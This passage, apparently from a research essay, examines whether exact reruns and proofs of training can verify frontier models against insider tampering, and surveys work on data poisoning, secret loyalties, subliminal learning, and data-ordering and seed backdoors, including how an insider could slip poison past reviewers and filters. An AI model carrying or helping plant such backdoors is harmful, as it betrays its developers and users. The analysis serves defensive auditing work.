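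The paper's example of the system's reliability uses different numbers. If somebody has corrupted 1 per cent of all steps and the auditor checks 1,000, the auditor will pick no corrupted step only about 4 times in 100,000. But a thousand full-step proofs would cost about $14 million. The ten full-step proofs in the cheap programme would include a corrupted step only about 10 per cent of the time, although the partial checks improve on that by an amount the paper doesn't calculate.

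According to the paper, the chance of catching an insider who alters a single step is the number of steps checked divided by the number of steps in the run. A thousand checks in a run of 100,000 steps would catch the insider 1 per cent of the time. The design is better suited to its original purpose of checking that a company hasn't used more computing power for training than it declared. If the company secretly doubled its data, seven random checks would expose it with 99 per cent probability.

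The claim also depends on parts that don't exist yet. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust the weights, for a full language model in floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems and say that failure would force them to redesign the system. They also need a network device that can hash traffic at full speed and a reliable way to match that traffic to the training calculations. Their cost estimates use an approximate processing speed that they say may be optimistic.

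Hardware faults are another problem. Processors occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, and a run of this size might have between 100 and 1,000 such faults. An insider could try to pass off tampering as one of them.

The design covers only pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every word. For reinforcement learning, the paper sketches an extension in which the developer commits to the seeds and proves that the model produced each rollout and that the declared grader scored it. It suggests starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where a fixed program can do the grading. The extension would be valuable for post-training, but for now it is a list of requirements.

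The word "possible" in the title is therefore a reasonable description of a research programme that would mostly provide assurance against large deviations. Someone worried about a single altered step would have to prove every step. At $14,000 each, proofs for 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the original training budget, and each proof would still check only a sample of the numbers inside its step. An exact rerun would cost about as much as the original run and would cover everything. The checkers would need to see the data and weights, but a company can usually give a second internal team that access.

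## The objection that approved data can carry the tampering

An exact rerun repeats everything in the record, including anything malicious that somebody approved. Suppose an insider writes forty poisoned examples that look like ordinary coding questions and submits them with 5,000 genuine ones. Two reviewers read a sample, see nothing odd and sign off. The company hashes the dataset and trains on it. A second team then fetches every input independently, repeats the run and gets identical weights, bit for bit. The team has confirmed the derivation claim, that the approved weights came only from the recorded inputs, but those inputs included the poisoned examples, so the rerun has reproduced the poisoned model.

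The claim that those inputs contained nothing malicious is false, and stricter checks of the same sort wouldn't reveal this. A processor would correctly attest that the approved code had read the approved data, and a zero-knowledge proof of every step would verify. An insider who knows that the company reruns its training therefore has good reason to get the poisoned data approved rather than bypass approval. A perfect match could even do harm if managers concluded that nobody needed to look at the data.

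### How few poisoned examples are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoning a model depends on the share of training data that is poisoned or on the absolute number of poisoned documents. If it depended on the share, large models would be fairly safe, because even 0.1 per cent of a huge dataset is a lot of text to insert unnoticed. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. The documents trained the models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase.

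The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet the attack required no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to an insider's situation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The poisoned model still refused when the trigger was absent, and did about as well on standard benchmarks as a clean one. A company therefore can't count on a large dataset to weaken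 the attack, or on ordinary tests to reveal it.

Producing gibberish on command is much simpler than acting on a secret loyalty, though, and Souly and colleagues say they don't know whether more complex behaviour takes more data. Some evidence suggests it does. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that a loyalty confined to narrow circumstances was hard to detect by questioning the finished model, even for auditors who knew whom it favoured. But instilling the loyalty took a training file of about 60,000 conversations, while a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply took fewer than 900 examples. If real loyalties need tens of thousands of examples, an insider has to get far more data past reviewers. More capable models may learn from fewer examples, so I wouldn't treat 60,000 as a minimum.

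Another result from Souly and colleagues makes it less attractive for an attacker to hide from spot checks by putting all the poison in one training step. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, attacks that packed poison densely into each batch needed more of it, possibly because the model has to take several steps in a row on poisoned data. The effect appeared only at high densities, but forty poisoned examples in a batch of 64 is a very high density.

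### What a filter lets through

Companies run automated filters over their data before people approve it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters that trains on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents. An attacker would have to submit 250,000 poisoned documents for 250 to survive. At 1,150 tokens each, that is about 287 million tokens, a tiny part of the training data. The last row of the table below extends their calculation to a filter that lets through a tenth as many poisoned documents.

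| Poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker must submit | Tokens | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 2.9 billion | 0.0029% |

The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any Souly and colleagues tested, and that every poisoned document has the same chance of going undetected. It uses a shorter document length than the 1,680 tokens in their paper, but the longer length would only raise the 287 million figure to 420 million.

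Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never flags clean data by mistake, which makes the defense look stronger than it would be. A corpus of 100 trillion tokens would contain about 87 billion documents of that length. If the filter wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, it would produce 87 million false alarms. The quarter of a million poisoned documents it caught would be lost among them, and nobody would notice the attack.

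The same arithmetic looks much better for the defender in post-training. In a dataset of a million examples, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand gives 1,000 flagged examples, which a few people could read in a week. An attacker who submitted forty poisoned examples would have about a 4 per cent chance of getting at least one past a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned examples.

That holds only if the attacker can't test examples against the filter. An insider who can run the filter will keep rewriting an example until it passes, so a catch rate measured on other people's poisoned data is little evidence of how well the filter catches data written to evade it. Banerjee and Aarne report that some poisoned data has escaped even filters whose operators knew what attack to look for. They suggest planting known malicious samples to see whether the filter still catches them. This is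 a good test of whether somebody has weakened the filter, but it can't show that the filter would catch an unfamiliar attack.

### Data that passes on a trait without mentioning it

Inspection is even less help against subliminal learning, which is why the lineage record has to name the model that wrote each synthetic example. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it:

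1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often after training, although a reviewer who read all 10,000 answers it trained on would see only lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that later work has also passed on backdoors this way.

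*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers one explanation. The instruction to love cats pushes the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student that learns to pick the same numbers learns a similar push. This would explain why a shared base model matters, since the same push may mean something quite different in an unrelated model.

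Later work casts doubt on Cloud and colleagues' finding that teacher and student must share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits transfer most consistently within one model family but can cross to another when the prompts cover many subjects. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which ordinary prose carried a trait between different architectures. A company therefore shouldn't approve a batch of synthetic data just because the model that wrote it comes from a different family than the model being trained.

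Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to be a dependable channel. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest when that set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model, whose teacher favoured wolves, mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training but in only 13 per cent with no system prompt, compared with 9 per cent before training.

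This objection is serious, at least for companies that train all the weights. But the open models in these tests had no more than 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tuned the models in which Cloud and colleagues got their reliable results. A fondness for wolves is also much simpler than a loyalty that plans ahead. Davidson's note for Forethought lists as an open research question whether innocuous-looking data could teach a model sophisticated malicious behaviour.

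### A compromised parent or teacher

A rerun of post-training starts from the parent checkpoint. It can confirm that both teams used the same file, but if somebody poisoned that file during pre-training, the tampering can remain even when every later step is clean and all the hashes match.

The strength of this objection depends largely on whether backdoors from poisoned data survive later training. Souly and colleagues didn't test this with realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings inconclusive. In one study, backdoors that made models produce gibberish lasted through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another group found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but it hadn't inserted them during pre-training. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German slowly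 weakened over at least 1,700 further steps on clean data.

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) argues that this kind of erosion makes the end of training the best time for an attacker to act. An attacker who inserted a loyalty earlier would also have to train the model to resist correction. He adds that frontier models don't really have an end of training, because companies keep updating them after release. Reviewers should probably look hardest at the last phases before a release, though the released model may be the starting point for the next one.

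A compromised teacher model harms its students through the synthetic data it generates. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* tracks traits through chains of models, each trained on the previous model's output. When a trait reached the first student, it faded slowly and was still present at the end of the chain. Retiring a compromised model would not be enough if its descendants were still in use.

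A lineage record can identify those descendants, but it can't establish that the ancestor was sound. To do that, the company would have to trace the chain through every parent and teacher back to random starting weights, checking the inputs at each stage. In practice it will stop at some older model that it has decided to trust, and the check would miss any tampering an insider had already done to that model.

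### A biased grader

In reinforcement learning, reviewers can approve a clean set of prompts and a grader whose code looks fine. But if the grader is a model, its weights can contain a bias that nobody can find by reading them. Suppose it scores answers slightly higher when they recommend one supplier. A second team that regenerates the rollouts and scores them with the approved grader will reproduce the bias exactly.

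Reviewers could look for this by giving the grader pairs of answers that differ only in the supplier's name. A consistent gap in the scores would be suspicious. But reviewers have to guess what to vary, and a grader with its own trigger might pass. Scoring a sample of rollouts with another developer's model would be a useful second check, since the same insider is less likely to have had access to both models.

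### The choice of seed and data order

Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) that someone who controls the order of the training data can tamper with a model without changing any examples. Training normally works because a random order makes each small batch roughly representative of the whole dataset. An attacker can instead choose unrepresentative batches that push the weights in a particular direction. The researchers used this method to slow or spoil learning, and to plant a backdoor using only clean data.

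In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In one of their constructions, the trainer runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and cheats only in the random numbers. Those numbers look random to anyone without a secret key, so even an inspector with the finished weights and all the training data can't detect the backdoor. A rerun that used the recorded random numbers would produce the same weights, so it wouldn't expose the tampering either.

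The proof about random numbers covers models much simpler than a language model, and Shumailov and colleagues worked with small models. Neither result shows that an insider could use a seed or a data ordering to give a frontier model a secret loyalty, but they do show that a seed or an ordering can't be assumed harmless just because it contains no text.

This is one of the easier gaps to close. Three people from different teams could each pick a number in private and deposit its hash after the other inputs are final. They would then reveal the numbers, and the software would combine them into the seed. As long as one of the three picked at random and nobody could back out after seeing the others' numbers, no one could steer the seed.

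The training code should also derive the order of the data from that seed. An insider who can supply a separate file listing the order of a million examples has an enormous number of orders to choose from. If engineers want a deliberate order, such as easy tasks before hard ones, reviewers should treat the rule that produces it as an input that needs approval. (A trainer who keeps a rounding log for auditors with different processors has a smaller freedom of the same sort.)

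### What the defenders gain from a complete record

A rerun can still help against an insider whose poisoned data was approved. If the company can show that nothing unrecorded affected the weights, the poison must be in files that it has kept. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first, while the defender can inspect both the data and the trained model afterwards. The defender can also re-examine both years later with methods that didn't exist when the reviewers approved the data. This reply follows from what an exact rerun is, so it doesn't depend on experimental evidence. However, keeping the files helps only if somebody eventually recognises the poison in them.

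Lamerton and Roger provide a little evidence that a search can work. They took 100 random conversations from each of several training mixtures and had an AI model rate how concerning each conversation was. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. The figure was 3 of 5 at 6.25 per cent and 1 of 3 at 3.125 per cent. They conclude that even one flagged sample is enough to start an investigation.

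These counts are very small, and the method looks weaker at realistic levels of poison. In each mixture, about 2 per cent of the clean conversations also got the highest rating, while well under half of the poisoned ones probably did. With forty poisoned examples in a million, the same rates would give the highest rating to roughly 16 of them and to more than 20,000 clean ones. That is still a useful reduction, since a company could have people or a stronger model read 20,000 examples closely. However, the poison in this experiment openly encouraged extreme acts, and Lamerton and Roger warn that such a monitor may miss subtler data altogether.

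A search is easier once investigators know what to look for, for example after customers complain that the model keeps recommending one supplier. Banerjee and Aarne think it should be easier to find the training data behind a known behaviour than to find unknown poison, but they list it as an open problem. There has been some progress, even with data that looks meaningless. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that Hu and colleagues recovered a teacher model's hidden trait by searching for the instruction that would best explain the data the teacher had generated. An investigator could try this only if the company had kept the data.

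With a complete record, the company can also retrain the model without the suspect items. Removing even forty harmless examples changes the weights, so the hashes won't match, and investigators have to compare how the two models behave. If the original favours the supplier and the retrained model doesn't, that is strong evidence that the suspect items caused the bias, especially if the result holds for several seeds.

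Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 didn't, which suggests that investigators needn't find every poisoned document. The same threshold can also mislead them. Suppose the data came from 64 sources, and investigators retrain repeatedly, each time leaving out half of the sources still under suspicion. Six rounds are enough to identify a single poisoned source. But if the insider spread the poison across many sources, each half may contain too little to produce the behaviour. Both retrained models would then look clean, and the investigators might wrongly conclude that the data wasn't the problem.

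There is good evidence that retraining works when investigators have found the poisoned data, because models trained with too little of it didn't acquire the backdoor. I know of no experiment in which a team started with only a suspicion, used lineage records to find the source, and then confirmed that retraining had worked. Investigators who don't know the trigger can't test whether retraining has removed the backdoor.

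The last reply concerns the people involved. Signed approvals show who let the poison in, which should deter some insiders. Banerjee makes a broader case that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment that arises by accident in training. He gives five reasons:

- An attacker whom the company catches and locks out can't easily try again, so the company can retrain with more confidence. Accidental misalignment may simply come back in the next run.
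- Auditors can test for loyalty to particular people. He counts about 25 high-priority candidates, or between 500 and 2,000 people if the list includes every insider with access to training.
- Attackers will probably need AI research agents to do the technical work, and will have to instruct them in plain language that a monitor can read.
- One attacker is unlikely to have reached every company, so models from different developers can check one another.
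- A defender with as much skill and computing power as the attacker can carry out the same attack in a test and study the traces it leaves. He calls this a weak claim, because an attack may leave no useful traces.

Banerjee offers arguments rather than test results, and claims only that the problem is easier than misalignment. He also concedes that a company can't reliably lock out or prosecute a foreign intelligence service. Lamerton and Roger's result counts somewhat against his point about candidates, since auditors in their tests usually missed the loyalty even when they knew the name. Banerjee's point about AI agents seems to me the most useful for record-keeping. An approver's signature may identify only an honest reviewer who was fooled, so the lineage record should also identify who wrote each batch of data and include the instructions they gave to any AI agent that helped.

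Davidson's note describes an experiment that could show how strong the replies are in combination. One team tries to poison a model without getting caught, while another has a complete record of the training data and can audit the resulting model. Whenever one team wins, it keeps its methods fixed while the other looks for a way to beat them. He suggests gradually giving the attackers more access, including the ability to test their data against the defenders' filters and to examine the model halfway through training, which is roughly the access a well-placed insider would have.

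## Whether large-scale post-training can be repeated bit for bit

Investigators can limit their search for poison to the files a company kept only if nothing else affected the model's weights. The best evidence for that is a rerun from those files that produces exactly the same weights. Srivastava and colleagues got exact matches with small models, even across three types of GPU. Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B on 48 GPUs and designed it so that anyone could replay a training step. Post-training a frontier model can take many more GPUs, and in reinforcement learning the generated text, tools and graders must match too.

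Supervised fine-tuning looks repeatable with today's software if the second run uses the same kind of machines in the same arrangement. Reinforcement learning looks repeatable too, if the company controls everything the model interacts with. If the model uses live tools or outside graders, the company can't regenerate those interactions and has to replay a recording of them, which is weaker evidence.

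### Why honest runs diverge

Processors round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of a long sum. During backpropagation, many parts of a GPU may add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Splitting the work across GPUs differently can also change the order, because each GPU adds up its own share first.

In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on four GPUs instead of two, changing nothing else, and some of the words it predicted changed. With 4-bit numbers, which make training cheaper, 18 times as many words changed as with 16-bit numbers. But when they repeated a training run on two GPUs, the results matched bit for bit in both formats.

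Software can also pick a different method for the same operation. Some libraries time several routines and keep the fastest, so a slight delay on one machine can change the choice. Software upgrades can also change the results. PyTorch, a widely used training library, has a deterministic mode, but its guarantee covers only one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). Intel's oneMKL library gives bit-identical results only if the program, the processor's instruction set and the number of threads stay the same.

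Different processors can get different results even for *a* × *b* + *c*, because some round the product before adding *c* and others round only at the end. For example, 1.05 × 1.05 is 1.1025. A processor that keeps three significant digits and rounds this to 1.10 before subtracting 1.10 gets 0, while one that rounds only at the end gets 0.0025. Donaghy and colleagues had to impose one rounding convention on every type of processor. They also made every processor treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, because Apple's GPUs do.

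| Cause of divergence | What changes | Can software fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing batch size | How a GPU groups its sums | Yes, with routines that always group them the same way |
| Unordered parallel addition | The order in which parts of a GPU add to a total | Yes, by fixing the order |
| Different split across GPUs | Which partial sums each GPU computes | Yes, by reusing the split or adding without rounding |
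| Automatic choice of routine | The method for an operation | Yes, by recording and fixing the choice |
| Restart on other machines | Data order, random numbers or processor type | Mostly, if the checkpoint is complete |
| New library version | Order or rounding within an operation | Yes, by archiving the old software |
| Silent hardware fault | One or more numbers, at random | No, but repetition can expose it |
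| Live tools and the timing of rollouts | The text the model trains on | No, the company has to record them |

*ReplayAudit* points out that a training run can't be resumed exactly from the weights alone. The checkpoint also needs the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the run's position in the learning-rate schedule and the data.

### How the number of users can change an answer

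A server that generates text handles many prompts in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with demand. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute a whole sum. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. Grouping the additions differently can change how the result is rounded. A prompt's answer can therefore depend on how many other prompts the server was handling.

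*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) identifies this as the main reason that language models give inconsistent answers even when they always choose the most likely word. The forward pass, the calculation that produces text, normally gives the same bits if the server repeats exactly the same batch. This counts against the explanation many engineers had given, that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order.

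The lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with no randomness in the choice of words. It got 80 different answers. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The remedy is batch-invariant computation, in which the software groups each sum the same way whatever the batch size. For example, attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier words, might have to combine 1,000 earlier entries. Ordinary software might split them into four groups of 250 when many cores are free and into fewer groups when they are not. Batch-invariant software always uses groups of 256, so it splits them into three full groups and one of 232. When every operation that adds numbers used routines like this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

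Deterministic software runs more slowly because it can't rearrange its work to keep every core busy. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model, generating 1,000 answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the lab improved one routine. The lab hadn't tried hard to optimise its code.

SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, soon adopted the lab's routines, added its own and reduced the slowdown. LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, reports in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that the program's deterministic mode was 34 per cent slower on average with the two faster versions of attention, compared with about 62 per cent for the lab's improved version. LMSYS also ran several tests that varied the batch, with 50 trials of each. Ordinary software produced as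 many as 18 different outputs in a test, while the deterministic mode always produced just one.

In 2025 this mode supported only dense models, and only if each model ran on one or two GPUs. Two GPUs work because *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* even with rounding, so the order of two partial sums doesn't affect the result. With three or more, the way the sums are grouped can change the result. The examples in SGLang's user documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, now include a mixture-of-experts model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents routines that give the same bits when the number of GPUs changes, and Rhyner and colleagues list the routines' overhead as 22 to 63 per cent.

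Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, object that batch invariance slows every request on a server even if only one user needs repeatable output. In one test, a server produced 931 tokens a second for 11 requests. When one request needed determinism, SGLang switched all 11 to the slower routines and speed fell to 415. Their alternative works like this:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens with ordinary fast software.
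2. It runs the model over those tokens again in one pass of a fixed size, which groups the sums the same way every time.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement and takes the next one from the second pass.
4. It discards anything after that and continues from there.

With this method, the same server produced 911 tokens a second. The second pass is quick because the model can process existing text in parallel, whereas it has to write new text one token at a time.

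Selective determinism helps less in reinforcement learning, because every rollout affects the weights and so has to be repeatable. Even when all requests needed determinism, the method was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and only 6 per cent slower in the other. Discarded tokens added at most 11 per cent to the number generated.

Much of the remaining slowdown may reflect immature software. Gond and colleagues found that the lab's matrix multiplication reached 194 trillion operations a second, against 527 trillion for Nvidia's standard routine. *EigenAI* (2026) reports deterministic routines that run at 95 to 98 per cent of the standard speed, though they are deterministic for a fixed batch, which is weaker than batch invariance.

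### Repeating the weight updates on many GPUs

In training, the company chooses the batch size, so it can use the same one in a rerun. The backward pass is harder to reproduce. FlashAttention-3, a popular implementation of attention, has a deterministic mode in which the parts of a GPU add their results in a fixed order, so some of them have to wait. *DASH* (2026) found that this can cut throughput by up to 37.9 per cent. Better scheduling made the deterministic backward pass of attention up to 1.28 times as fast. The paper also describes deterministic training as an increasingly common industry practice, mainly because it helps engineers find out why a run has gone wrong.

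How much bit-for-bit repeatability slows training depends on how much the hardware setup may differ between runs. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2 per cent for Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software, which guarantees identical bits only if the company repeats the run with the same arrangement of GPUs. For OPEN-1B, whose training steps match across different makes of processor, they give a running time 5.2 to 6.8 times that of ordinary 16-bit training.

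A second team inside the same company can usually repeat the run with the same type of GPU, the same split of the work and the archived software, which is cheaper than matching results across different hardware. Matching across hardware becomes important when investigators want to check a model years later and the old GPUs are gone, or when the company wants the second run on hardware that doesn't share a flaw with the first.

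Rhyner and colleagues found a way to get matching results across hardware with less computation when training in 4-bit numbers. Manufacturers round intermediate results differently, so fixing the order of addition isn't enough. If a sum needs no rounding, though, it gives the same result on any hardware and in any order. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 4 + 4 gives 108 in any order, because every intermediate result fits. Four-bit numbers are so coarse that GPUs can usually add their products in a 32-bit format without rounding. In tests on the 8-billion-parameter model, at least 99.2 per cent of matrix multiplication results needed no rounding in that format. The software uses little computation to check whether a result is certain to be exact, and recomputes it exactly if not.

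With this method they trained the Qwen model for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia GPUs and got the same bits throughout. On AMD GPUs, the bits also stayed the same when the data, the matrix multiplications and the text were split differently among the processors. Each step took 12 to 60 per cent longer than in ordinary 4-bit training for large inputs, and up to 77 per cent longer for small ones. That is a much smaller slowdown than with the OPEN-1B approach, but the run was short, and it trained the model on web text rather than with reinforcement learning.

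*ReplayAudit* reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It used LoRA, which updates far fewer weights than full post-training.

### What DeepSeek has shown

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, makes the most ambitious claim. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes routines meant to give the same bits in pre-training, post-training and serving. The larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. If the claim holds, determinism is practical for models about a thousand times the size of OPEN-1B.

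DeepSeek explains its methods in enough detail to make the claim credible. For attention, it wrote two routines that add numbers in the same order, one for when the GPU is full and one that spreads leftover work across idle cores. In the backward pass, each part of a GPU adds to its own total, and the software then combines the totals in a fixed order. In mixture-of-experts models, tokens from several GPUs can also arrive at an expert in a different order each time, so DeepSeek's software works out their positions beforehand.

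DeepSeek calls the overhead of these routines "minimal" and says its matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual method in most major scenarios. Its account of the routines doesn't give a figure for the slowdown of a whole training run or describe training a model twice and comparing the weights. The benefits it lists are debugging, analysis of instability and consistent behaviour after training, none of which requires a complete second run.

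Repeating DeepSeek's post-training would mean repeating many runs. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trains a single model to imitate the specialists on text that this single model generates. A second team would need to reproduce every specialist before it could reproduce the final model, and a one-bit error in any specialist could change the final hash.

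| Work | Model size | What matched |
|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | Hashes of pre-training steps repeated after restarts |
| LMSYS | 8 billion | Curves from two reinforcement learning runs |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 8 billion | Complete training state over 200 steps |
| *ReplayAudit* | 7 to 14 billion | 2,100 LoRA fine-tuning steps |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 1.6 trillion | Routines designed to match; no comparison of two full runs reported with them |

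No frontier developer appears to have published a comparison of the final weights from two complete post-training runs. Based on the results in the table, a company could probably produce identical weights if it designed for this from the start. But those tests used only a few dozen GPUs, so they could easily have missed a rare cause of divergence that would show up with thousands.

### Repeating reinforcement learning

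Reinforcement learning usually uses one program to generate the rollouts and another to update the weights. The two programs often use different routines and split the model differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same words. The training program therefore updates the weights using text that was sampled from slightly different probabilities than the ones it computes.

This difference between the two programs can ruin a training run. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without correcting for it, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the lab either applied a correction or made the programs agree bit for bit. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to want bitwise agreement, even if they aren't worried about insider tampering. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an open-source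 run that achieved bitwise agreement with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Agreement between the two programs neither guarantees repeatability nor is required for it. The programs could agree within each run while the runs diverge, for instance because the second run received its prompts in a different order. They could also disagree in exactly the same way in both runs, which would be enough for a rerun to reproduce the original.

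LMSYS tested repeatability by combining SGLang with slime, an open-source program for reinforcement learning. Rollouts need random choices so that the model tries different answers, and SGLang makes those choices repeatable with a seed. The developers also turned on deterministic modes in the training software and replaced FlashAttention-3 with an older version. Two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model then produced identical curves. slime's *Reproducibility* gives the settings and a script for a smaller model.

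Identical curves are good evidence that two runs matched bit for bit, because a single different word tends to change later rollouts. They are weaker evidence than identical hashes, since two sets of weights could differ in ways too small to show up on a graph. The same developers ran both experiments, and neither run used thousands of GPUs.

Fixing the seeds isn't enough to reproduce a run when generation and training overlap. LMSYS's *slime* (2025) supports this asynchronous arrangement, and Apple's *RLAX* (2025) is built around it. In *RLAX*, the training program regularly publishes new weights while other machines fetch the latest version and generate rollouts. A machine that fetches its weights a second later in the rerun may get version 412 instead of 411, and it then generates different text even with the same seed.

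A company can fix this by recording, for each rollout, which version of the weights produced it and which training step used it. If a machine switches versions partway through a rollout, the record also has to include the token where it switched. The rerun then follows the recorded schedule, and faster machines wait for slower ones when necessary.

Rollouts that use tools are harder to repeat. Miles, a large-scale post-training system that builds on slime's design, gives each multi-step rollout its own isolated environment, according to LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* (2026). Isolation helps because a company can save and hash an environment's files before the model starts work. But a web search may return different pages the next day, and timing can vary even in a closed environment. If a coding task allows 60 seconds for the tests, a program that finishes in 59 seconds on one machine might take 61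 on another, which would change its reward from 1 to 0.

Model graders can be repeatable if the company keeps their weights and runs them itself with deterministic software. If the grader is an outside company's model, its owner may update or withdraw it. Human ratings can't be regenerated, because the same person may give a different answer the second time. In both of these cases, the company can only record the original response.

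### Regenerating the rollouts or replaying a recording

With the record, the second team can either regenerate and rescore every rollout, or take the recorded rollouts and rewards as inputs and repeat only the weight updates. Repeating only the updates avoids most of the difficulties with timing, tools and graders. Recording what can't be controlled has worked on a smaller scale. Hatta describes a system that recorded and replayed the sources of randomness, corrected nondeterministic operations, and reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly.

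The recordings take up little space. One million 10,000-token rollouts contain 10 billion tokens, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes per token. By comparison, the weights of a single 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes. Tool outputs, especially images, would add to the total.

The recording must also contain the probability that the generating program gave each token, unless the generating and scoring programs agree bit for bit. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* explains that the update weights each token by the scoring program's probability divided by the generating program's. If both are 0.2, the ratio is 1. An insider who changed the recorded 0.2 to 0.1 would double the ratio, and could make the model learn more from that token without changing the text of the rollout. Most algorithms cap the ratio, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

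| | Regenerate everything | Replay the recording |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be repeatable | Generation, tools, grading and weight updates | Weight updates |
| Unrecorded training example | Detected | Detected |
| Altered optimizer or training code | Detected | Detected |
| Edited rollout | Detected | Missed |
| Unapproved grader or edited reward | Detected | Missed |
| Live web searches | Usually impossible to repeat | No obstacle |

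Replay therefore supports a narrower version of the derivation claim, one that takes the recorded rollouts and rewards as given. Still, an insider can no longer add training data without leaving it in the record, so the company knows to examine the recorded rollouts and rewards next.

A second team can check the rewards separately by rerunning a test suite on the recorded answers or running the approved grader over them, without generating new answers. The rollouts need a different kind of check.

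### Testing whether the stated checkpoint wrote the rollouts

A checker can run the stated checkpoint over a recorded rollout to see whether the model would have written it. Because the text already exists, the model doesn't have to generate it and can calculate the probabilities at every position in parallel. Gond and colleagues estimate that this kind of pass is usually 10 to 100 times more efficient than generation.

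In tests on an H100 GPU, checking an 8-billion-parameter model's output took as little as 0.05 milliseconds per token. At that rate, checking 10 billion tokens would take about six days on one GPU, or less than an hour and a half on 100. A larger model would take longer, but the work is easy to divide because each rollout can be checked separately once the relevant checkpoint is available.

If the generating and training programs agree bit for bit, a checker can recalculate each token's probability and compare it with the recorded one. The two should be identical, so any difference is a reason to investigate. Thinking Machines Lab measured the average difference between its two programs' predictions. The difference stayed at zero throughout the run when the programs agreed bit for bit. With ordinary software and a correction, it hovered around 0.001 with occasional spikes.

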